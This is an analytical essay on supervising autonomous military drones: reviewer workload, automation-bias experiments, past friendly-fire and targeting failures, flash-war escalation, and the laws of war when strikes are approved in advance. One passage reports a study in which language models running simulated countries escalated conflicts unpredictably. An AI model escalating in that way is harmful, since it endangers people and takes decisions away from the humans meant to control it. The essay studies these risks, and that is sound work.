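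On these terms one person can supervise many machines. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated a swarm commander's workload during DARPA's exercises in mock towns. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. Swarm commanders also get considerable help from other people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a team in the same programme divided the work into five roles. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan during the mission, an operator turned the plan into swarm tactics, and an engineer looked after the machines. Others ran operations and support in the field.

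Supervising a hundred machines is easier than approving their engagements, because each approval request takes a person's attention, while a drone that is flying well does not. The number of requests depends on how many possible targets the machines find. If each machine finds one every ten minutes and a review takes 30 seconds, twenty machines send two requests a minute, enough to keep one reviewer working without a break. A formation of that size, about a small platoon, would need a second reviewer, and a battalion-sized formation of 300 would need more than 15.

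That is a heavy load for one person, but 20 or so reviewers for 300 machines are far fewer than 300 pilots. The formation can also reduce the load, for instance by merging five drones' reports of the same tank into one request or by letting the machines decide when to ask. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots decided whether a problem was worth interrupting the operator, which cut the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with a simple queue. A robot stuck behind a fence can solve the problem itself or move on instead of asking, but an army would have to make sure that an armed drone that doesn't ask for approval can only move on.

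### Where seconds decide and where they don't

The case against requiring approval for each engagement is clearest for defence against incoming munitions. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that destroy an approaching rocket within milliseconds, and systems that intercept shells and mortar bombs have only seconds. A person who took 30 seconds to review each engagement would answer after the impact. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik argues that the law should require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement, but she excludes these defensive systems. A bill in the US House of Representatives also makes an exception for missile defence.

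Viteznik bases the five-second pause partly on research on drivers who resume control from an automated car. They need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and gain little from having more than about seven. She also cites the British Tornado jet that a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down in 2003, when the battery's operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. That was not enough time, so a five-second pause would guarantee very little. It would also add very little delay in counterfire, where the whole process takes two to three minutes. If the link is cut, the pause has no effect because no human can intervene during it.

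Human approval causes no significant delay in a planned attack on a fixed target. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites, dropping 14 very large bombs within about 25 minutes. Burak Oktenli, who wants separate software to check machines' actions against a commander's authority, uses the raid as a model in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*. The crews did not decide whether to attack or which weapon to use, because planners had settled those questions over the preceding years. He accepts that this was an easy case, because there were few targets and analysts had watched them for years.

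Formations would mostly fight between these extremes, against vehicles, launchers and defended positions. A five-minute wait for approval makes no difference against a trench the enemy has held for a week, but it is too long for a launcher that drives off after three minutes, and even a prompt review may take too long then. The forecast that the side that waits will lose is therefore most plausible for hunting mobile weapons, and much less plausible for the rest of what a platoon or battalion does.

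High totals can make the time for each decision look shorter than it is. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* calculates that this leaves roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision, which assumes that one team made all the decisions one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes for each, and officers can review fixed targets before a campaign starts. The US Army's target of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, would leave less time even with more teams, since a hundred teams would have six minutes for each decision.

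Faster strikes also help little if the rest of the army is slow, for example if a formation saves 30 seconds on every strike but can't recognise the enemy's new camouflage for a year. The 82nd Airborne brigade needed weeks of coordination to make minor changes to how data moved between its systems. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves note that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine.

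Waiting can also be useful. A counterfire radar shows where a gun fired from, but not whether the gun is still there or what is next to it. A second source may show both a minute later. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* gives an example in which the reasons to wait are political. Intelligence has found a senior enemy commander in a compound, and the strike would be lawful. But the compound is close to a revered cultural site, and the commander is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Striking would almost certainly end the talks, while waiting risks losing the commander. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Oktenli notes that allied operations also need time so that national commanders can use their right to refuse a strike.

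Hitting the wrong target quickly is worse than acting slowly. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data were about nine years old, from when the building was part of a military compound. Oktenli blames the compressed targeting process, arguing that it left no time to check the data. That is plausible but hard to establish. The data had been wrong for years before the targeting was rushed, and in 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of mistaken information, without using AI. More time would have prevented the strike on the school only if someone had used it to check how old the data were.

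### The War College's doubts about human-machine teams

Some of the delay might be worth accepting if people and machines together made better decisions than machines alone, as US policy has long assumed. Hill and Gerras question this assumption in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, which also argues that delays compound. They break the assumption into four steps: people can do things that machines can't, machines can do things that people can't, the two together therefore have more abilities than either alone, and so a team of both will perform better. They accept the first three steps, at least for the sake of argument, but reject the fourth because people's abilities don't help if the work moves too fast for people to use them.

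The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the chocolates or hide them in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise in a similar way:

- They may bundle many recommendations into a single approval, so that they no longer know what they have approved.
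- They may accept whatever the AI recommends. One user of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly picked bombing targets in Gaza, spoke of spending 20 seconds on each.
- They may change the settings without permission, for example so that fewer cases reach a person.

All of these clear the queue, but the army still has the delay of a human step even though the machine is making the judgement, and its reports still describe a human in the loop. The Cipher Brief's article calls this the worst of both options. It recommends either making real review possible, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

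Hill and Gerras support their proposed mechanism with reports from Gaza but don't measure it. Their argument depends on requests arriving at a pace nobody can slow down. In the queue example, it holds only above two requests a minute, and an army can partly control whether it exceeds that limit through the number of reviewers it employs and the number of requests its machines may send. The 2025 experiments don't settle the matter because they compared people working alone with people using AI tools, and their published results don't cover machines acting alone. However, fewer than half of the human plans in the third experiment would have worked, which weakens the idea that people plan better than machines. Whether human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes is a separate question with its own evidence.

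Hill and Gerras conclude that armed forces will probably build machines that make lethal decisions on their own, and that the United States should try to lead. They would require such systems to outperform the best human experts in rigorous tests. An army that followed this standard would give up human approval because the machine had performed better than people, which is a stronger reason than the need for speed. But testing single decisions wouldn't show what happens when two such machines encounter each other.

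### Escalation between two fast forces

Petraeus and Flanagan themselves warn that if one side attacks at machine speed, the other side's automated defences may respond in kind, and within minutes the two could be in an exchange that no commander intended. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018).

The name comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down about 600 points in five minutes. The index regained most of the loss within the next twenty minutes. No single program had malfunctioned badly enough to explain the crash. In one important futures market, an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and regulators later extended such "circuit breakers" to individual shares.

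The comparison with the 2010 crash is worrying mainly because war lacks the safeguards that stock exchanges have. An exchange can halt trading for everybody at once, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the crash, but nobody can halt both armies or cancel a strike. Each army also keeps its software secret, so no one can test beforehand how the two will interact. But weapons take time to reach their targets, and a formation of 30 drones that starts an unintended fight has only those 30 to use. The fight becomes a war only if larger forces join in automatically or leaders mistake a software reaction for a deliberate attack. A flash war is therefore more likely to begin as a border incident than as a general offensive, and the greatest danger is that the two governments will misinterpret it.

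Evidence from wargames is limited. In a game that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also set their systems to higher levels of autonomy to show resolve, so the other side had to interpret those settings as political signals. This was one game in which people imagined how future machines would behave, so it can't show how often this would happen. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), five language models ran simulated countries, and all five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are several generations old and were choosing policies over simulated days, so the study is weak evidence about drones that react within seconds.

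A pause like the one used in stock markets would only slow an exchange of attacks. Suppose each side's machines answer an attack within one second. Ignoring flight times, they could trade 300 responses in the five minutes a commander might need to find out what is happening. If both sides waited five seconds before each response, they could still trade 60, too many for anyone to follow. A limit of ten strikes an hour, divided among the machines before launch, would end the exchange at ten strikes even if no one was monitoring it.

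Separating defence from retaliation would help more. Machines could shoot down incoming munitions at once but would need a person's approval to attack whatever launched them. This keeps the response fast where seconds matter, and it breaks the cycle of retaliation because a destroyed shell gives the other side's machines nothing to respond to. The drawback is that enemy guns get more time to move, which fast counterfire is meant to prevent. An army might reasonably accept this delay on a tense border but not in the middle of a war, when escalation is no longer the main fear.

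Agreements between rivals could cover what one army can't control alone. Hill and Gerras want new forms of arms control for such systems, which they expect to limit the weapons' use and spread rather than prevent their development. But rivals would find it hard to verify a limit that exists only in software.

Petraeus and Flanagan want people to keep the decision on when to escalate, but a formation that has lost contact can't get that decision from them. News of a ceasefire wouldn't reach it either, just as the major's recall didn't reach the patrol in the valley.

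## What a human reviewer adds

Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how often a reviewer changes a decision for the better.

### What armies expect from a reviewer

Suppose the major's patrol has a working link, and its software labels an object on the valley road as an armoured vehicle and requests an operator's approval to destroy it. She might have information the software lacks, for example that a farmer parks a tracked excavator there. She might understand the wider situation, for example that the enemy unit in the valley began negotiating its surrender at midnight. She might decide that destroying the vehicle would be wrong although the major's orders permit it. An investigator can also ask her the next day to answer for her decision. The table lists what she needs for each of these.

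| What she contributes | Information | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | A source other than the image that the software has already labelled | Enough to consult that source | Authority to hold the strike until she has an answer |
| Context | Knowledge of the valley and of recent events | Little if she has followed the patrol all night, much more if she has just taken over | Authority to refuse a target that fits the orders |
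| A moral decision | Who would probably die and what the strike would achieve | Enough to think about both | Confidence that a refusal won't end her career |
| Responsibility | A record of what she saw | Enough for blame to be fair | A real choice, or she answers for a decision she didn't make |

The army can easily make a human reviewer responsible on paper by logging her name, but she may not feel responsible. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes how soldiers and commanders may unconsciously shift accountability to an AI system because it recommended or confirmed their choice. An investigator would then blame the reviewer for a decision she believed the software had made.

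### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

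Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was often right. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice but would be no use as reviewers.

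In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the civilians in 9.0%. These shares seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, a statistical model puts the rates at about 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the source had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the civilians.

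Kahn and colleagues report much more algorithm aversion than automation bias. Both groups kept their own answer in about 45% of the rounds although the AI's advice was right. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets played about 524 easier rounds with AI advice and the comparison counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. The more useful result is that cadets who could do the task and see the evidence rejected most of the bad advice. However, they were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and officers in battle may behave differently.

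The largest experiment with soldiers, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a close copy of an AI system used in real targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. When the system explained its recommendations, participants became less averse to them and weighed them more thoughtfully. In a Carnegie Endowment article (2026), a researcher describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system.

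These results count against the idea that soldiers simply obey machines. But people can be reluctant to follow a machine without being good at catching mistakes. An officer who distrusts every AI recommendation equally will refuse good ones along with bad ones, and may approve a colleague's mistake because a colleague made it.

In a different experiment, civilians usually reversed their judgement when a machine disagreed with them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed,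 participants reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Online, their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, worse than guessing.

The difference probably comes largely from what people could check. The cadets could look at the wings and tail again. In Holbrook and colleagues' task the symbol had disappeared, so participants had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's opinion. The task does not resemble real military target identification, as its designers acknowledge, but a reviewer who receives only a label and a blurred picture is in a similar position. Participants were at least less willing to reverse a judgement that the people in the image were civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice.

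There is less evidence from trained personnel doing something close to their real job. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, 2025) kept 36 active-duty US military personnel awake for about 24 hours. The personnel searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions, three of them with software that circled likely targets. They accepted between 21% and 27% of the software's false cues and rejected between 17% and 22% of its correct ones. When rested, they found 79% of the targets, with or without the software.

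Tiredness did not make the reviewers less accurate, but it made them more confident about their false alarms. A commander who used the reviewers' confidence to decide which targets to pursue would get worse guidance when they were tired. The sessions lasted more than an hour on average, so the results may not apply to decisions made in seconds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Patriot air-defence system can, in some settings, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In early April a Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

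The software has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its tracking and identification functions. An error in the automated aid started the sequence, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped it continue. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, in Small Wars Journal, reports that a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found more causes, including poor awareness of the situation, operating rules, displays, software and the operators' trust in the system.

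In the Tornado case, the people supervising the system had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary. They had little independent information, because the system they were supposed to check also supplied their picture of the sky. If they held fire and the warning was right, they could be killed. Under those conditions, human supervision gave the aircraft almost no protection. The most important lesson for an army is about its reliance on automated settings, because commanders could have changed that practice before the war without improving the software.

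Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Patriot and similar older systems run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to a launch. This is much harder with software that has learned from examples.

The opposite failure killed far more people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If an army responded to *Vincennes* by removing people from the decision, it would lose the human check that was missing in the Patriot cases. Having people decide everything to avoid errors like Patriot's would risk another *Vincennes*. In all of these cases, the crews had little time to check whether the machine was right.

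### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 was different, because the building had not moved and nobody needed to decide within minutes. Most public information about the decision comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg, and newspapers have relayed their accounts.

By about 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the old military compound, and a year later they showed a football field, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list a Revolutionary Guard facility. The article adds that targeting officials reportedly used an image about seven years old that did not show the school.

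Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps to prioritise targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, which it considered the government's job, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

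Much less is known about the approval itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI decided by itself to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, and Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. Petraeus was speaking at a conference, not reporting the inquiry's findings. It is not publicly established who approved the strike, how long that person spent on it or which images they saw. It is also unclear whether the strike would have gone ahead without Maven, since an officer working on paper from the same database would also have seen the site listed as a military facility.

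Petraeus may well be right, in which case human approval failed at Minab. A person approved a single engagement against a fixed target, which is the strictest form of approval and the most likely to work. But it could not help if the approver saw only the old classification.

### A gunner's 80% and an algorithm's 98.8%

Eric Wesley, a retired general who helped lead the US Army's modernisation command, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, doubt that human approval makes strikes safer. In Small Wars Journal, they note that a soldier who correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reach about 98.8%. They ask what an army protects by treating human action as the safety standard.

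The figure for gunners comes from John Murray, the retired general who commanded Army Futures Command. Warrior Maven's *Warfare Commander Says AI Will Dominate Future Hyperactive Battlefield* also gives 80%. But in July 2021 Murray told the American broadcaster NPR that gunners had needed 90%, according to a news item copied in *Future soldier technology*, a forum thread. Either figure is a pass mark, which many gunners presumably exceeded, while 98.8% is the software's actual score. A fair test would show gunners and the software the same images in the same conditions. The software might well do better on that test too, but its accuracy would depend on where the images came from. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany.

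An accuracy of 98.8% is also a poor guide to how many of the software's proposed targets are right, because that depends on the base rate, the share of objects that are valid targets. Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are valid targets, and correctly labels 98.8% of the valid targets and 98.8% of the rest. It nominates about 49 of the valid targets and about 11 of the other 950 objects, so nearly one nomination in five is wrong. The table shows how the share of wrong nominations changes with the number of valid targets.

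| Valid targets among 1,000 objects | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 494 | 6 | 1% |
| 50 | 49 | 11 | 19% |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 55% |

So the same software is excellent against an armoured column in open country, but most of its nominations are wrong on a road full of civilian traffic. A gunner who correctly classified 80% of valid targets and 80% of everything else would do far worse in the example with 50 valid targets, making 40 correct nominations and 190 wrong ones. Wesley and Poynton are right that nobody should replace the software with such a gunner.

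But a reviewer looks only at the 60 or so objects that the software has nominated. If she catches half of its errors and approves all the valid targets, about six wrong nominations remain, and the wrong share falls from 19% to roughly 10%. If she judges 80% of both the valid and the wrong nominations correctly, only two wrong ones remain, but she also rejects about ten valid targets. The participants in Smith and colleagues' sonar study performed at about that level. Even a reviewer much less accurate than the software can therefore remove most of its errors, though some targets will escape. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the wrong nominations are, since striking a wreck wastes ammunition and striking a bus kills its passengers.

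This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If both rely on the same grainy images, both may mistake an excavator for an armoured vehicle, and she would then catch far fewer than 80% of the errors.

Reliable software also makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are valid targets, fewer than one in 80 of the nominations a reviewer sees would be wrong, and the reviewer could easily stop looking for errors.

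### When approval becomes a ritual

Wesley and Poynton describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to respond. The software has already found and classified the target, and the operator has no time to check its work independently. They write that the operator's click "may reassure the public" but may also become a ritual. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Her example is the launch of an F/A-18 by catapult from an aircraft carrier, during which pilots must keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer is more reliable. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible but does not steer.

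Having too many targets to review can have the same effect as having only seconds to decide. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, which is more than one a minute, day and night. People still validate targets and allocate munitions, but the article asks when validation by exhausted analysts becomes a fiction. It adds that observers have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza, though the evidence for that is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of the Israeli system Lavender had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect, and attribute the results to the confidence level commanders chose to accept.

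If operators approve recommendations without checking them because they lack time, information or authority, an army can conclude that it should give them what they lack. The Israeli participants weighed recommendations more carefully when the system explained them. The Cipher Brief recommends limiting the number of priority alerts each person receives, providing reasons and a confidence score with each recommendation, and regularly auditing how often people overrule the software. It also advises armies to treat approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning.

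Whether a high approval rate is a warning sign depends on the share of objects that are valid. If 50 of the 1,000 objects are valid, a careful reviewer should refuse nearly one request in five, so a 99% approval rate would mean she was missing almost every error. If 500 are valid, 99% is about right. An army could test its reviewers more directly by mixing in images for which it already knows the answer.

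Better review is a convincing reply to Wesley and Poynton when the obstacle is workload or poor design, but it fails against an incoming rocket or when jamming has cut the link. Wesley and Poynton would put the human judgement earlier, in the limits a commander sets before launch. Those limits can do more than Wesley and Poynton claim, because they determine the base rate, the share of valid targets among the things the software examines. If the major studies the valley and authorises attacks only on a stretch of road that civilians have abandoned, most of what the software finds there will be a valid target, and few of its nominations will be wrong. On a busy road, no plausible gain in the software's accuracy would reduce errors as much. But the limits protect civilians only while the major's information remains true, and a family returning home that night would drive into the zone where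 the software has the least supervision.

### Monitoring and second sources

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that operators should stop second-guessing single decisions and watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers look for clues in a van's movements and timing to judge whether it is harmless or full of explosives. He reasons that engineers can build these clues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that otherwise they amount to intuition under stress. He therefore wants commanders to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against attacks on harmless vans.

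Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model. If a situation is so new that software trained on extensive data can't handle it, he doubts that one operator under extreme pressure would do better. But the operator only has to notice that something is odd and hold fire, even if she can't classify the van correctly. She may also know something the sensors can't pick up, such as a villager's phone call about a wedding. His argument is strongest when, as he puts it, the operator has no more information than the system, but an army can often give the operator more.

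Monitoring catches a kind of error that individual review misses. One picture of a tractor labelled as a missile launcher may look convincing, but an operator who sees that eight of the last twelve "launchers" stood in farmyards will suspect the software, which may not detect its own errors. Jules Hurst, writing in a collection of articles from the Modern War Institute, notes that a driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, while a self-driving car might carry on. He would let recognition algorithms run unsupervised only if mistakes do little harm compared with the benefit, if people can reverse the harm, or if an operator can limit the risk.

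However, a monitor learns from completed strikes, so the first few tractors and their drivers are lost. She also needs a communications link to receive pictures of the results and stop the machines. For a formation that may lose contact, a commander could instead set a small number of engagements after which the machines must stop until someone has examined the results. This would limit the damage a fault could do before a person had a chance to notice it.

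A second source can catch an error before the strike, but its value depends on how independent it is of the first. Two programs that analyse the same photograph will often make the same mistake, and two databases that copy from each other always will. Either a recent satellite image or the analyst's note would have exposed the error in Minab. In the earlier example, a second source that wrongly confirmed one in ten of the 11 wrong nominations would leave about one of them in place. A bill in the US Congress would require such a check against a source not generated by AI alone.

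After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Palantir has also built tools to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, Hindustan Times reports. These tools could work well if they search records outside the main database, since people read thousands of old notes slowly and badly. If they read only the main database, they will find a consistent record of a military facility and have nothing to flag.

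Machines in a formation can partly check one another's observations while the links between them work. A drone behind a vehicle may see that what a drone in front identified as a turret is a load of pipes. But the second drone won't catch a mistake that both make because they run the same software, and it can't discover that the vehicle's crew has agreed to surrender.

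## Law and responsibility when approval is given in advance

A commander who approves attacks before launch must also judge before launch whether they will be lawful. Apart from its rules on mines, international humanitarian law has no rules written for autonomous weapons, but its general rules bind anyone who launches such a weapon.

### The duties of an attacker

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, treats the rules below as customary law, which binds all states.

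- **Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52).** Attackers may direct operations only against military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 51(4) also prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
- **Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)).** Attackers may not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
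- **Precautions (Article 57).** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose means that minimise civilian harm and, unless circumstances prevent it, warn civilians.
- **Cancellation (Article 57(2)(b)).** Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
- **Surrender (Articles 40 and 41).** Attackers may not target people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

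These duties fall on people, because a machine cannot break the law. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore says that person must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period of operation.

### One hour in a corridor

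Wesley and Poynton warn that an operator's final click can become a ritual. In their Small Wars Journal article, they imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour. The commander also sets the target characteristics, the confidence the software needs and the conditions for aborting.

Suppose a colonel gives twelve drones advance authorisation for a road corridor between 6:00 and 7:00 in the morning. Jamming cuts the link at 6:20. At 6:40, either three cars full of families turn onto the road close behind an enemy troop carrier, or a troop carrier stops and its crew raise their hands.

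**Distinction** is the easiest duty to fulfil in advance. An armoured troop carrier is a military objective by nature and will almost certainly still be one at minute 40, but a civilian lorry that an army borrows to move soldiers is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The colonel could have foreseen that vehicles such as a tracked excavator or an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, might resemble her targets, and the formation has to tell them apart by itself. If she should have expected civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, the ICRC would consider the launch itself an indiscriminate attack.

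Proportionality matters even if every drone recognises the cars, because the explosion that destroys the carrier may kill the people behind it. The legal test is what the colonel should have expected. If the villages had been empty for weeks and the road was closed, she had little reason to expect families. But if her own artillery started shelling the next village at six, she should have expected people to flee along the road.

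The military advantage can change too. Destroying the first carrier might stop an enemy column, while destroying one abandoned in a ditch might achieve very little. The ICRC wants attackers to assess the advantage of each strike separately, unless the strikes are part of one concerted attack, for example on the radars of a single air-defence system.

The formation can't weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but it can follow a cruder rule of holding fire whenever it detects a car or a person within a set distance of the target. This rule is stricter than the law, which permits some civilian harm. It works only if the drones can detect the cars and people, and an enemy could exploit it by driving close to civilian traffic, although Article 51(7) prohibits using civilians as shields.

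**Precautions** are mostly the colonel's job before launch. She could study fresh images at five to six, warn the villagers to stay off the road and pick the quietest hour. She also has to consider other weapons. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made possible. If drones on fibre-optic cables could have reached the corridor, their pilots might have seen the families, and the law may have required her to use them. If no cable was long enough, she has a much better defence.

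**Cancellation** is the duty the broken link affects most. At minute 41 a villager phones to report the cars. The colonel knows that a strike could kill families, but she can't stop it. She could argue that she did everything feasible, because she had no way to cancel the attack after minute 20. That defence is weaker if the attack began when she activated the drones. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon starts at activation or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues for activation, because that is the last moment when a person can assess the attack. On that view, the colonel began an attack knowing she might become unable to cancel it. If she had made the drones' authority expire ten minutes after their last contact, they would have stopped attacking at minute 30, before the cars arrived.

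**Surrender** is harder to settle in advance. The colonel could have foreseen that a crew might give up, as Russian soldiers have done in front of Ukrainian robots. But people were watching those surrenders through cameras, and in the corridor the formation has to recognise a surrender without human help. If the crew leave their carrier and walk away, the drones may destroy the empty vehicle, which is usually lawful. If the crew wave a white cloth from the hatch, software that looks only for armoured vehicles may kill them.

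Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. But Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people whom an attacker *should* recognise as surrendering, so a commander who chose to rely on poor sensors has a weak excuse for failing to recognise a surrender.

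### The case for approving attacks in advance

Wesley and Poynton argue that the colonel already exercised human judgement when she decided where, when, against whom and within what limits the drones could attack. They ask why another person should have to repeat that judgement in the final second. In their view, the law protects human life and attaches no special value to pulling the trigger.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, explains how an army could organise approval in advance. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He says that if trained and certified staff plan a lawful attack, their planning provides the necessary human judgement, as it does for other destructive munitions. Divisions or higher headquarters might authorise the most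 controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could authorise others. Staff would use a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, targets and how long a system may operate without human contact.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes a similar argument in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He considers human judgement sufficient if a person deliberately started the sequence in which the weapon chooses its target, and did so to carry out a lawful attack. That person must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.

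Work's example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each one finds and attacks its own target within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators. This is a convincing argument against approving each munition separately, but it doesn't justify an hour of independent operation. Families don't have time to drive into the area between the bomb's release and impact, but they have had 40 minutes to drive into the corridor.

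### The case for judging each attack

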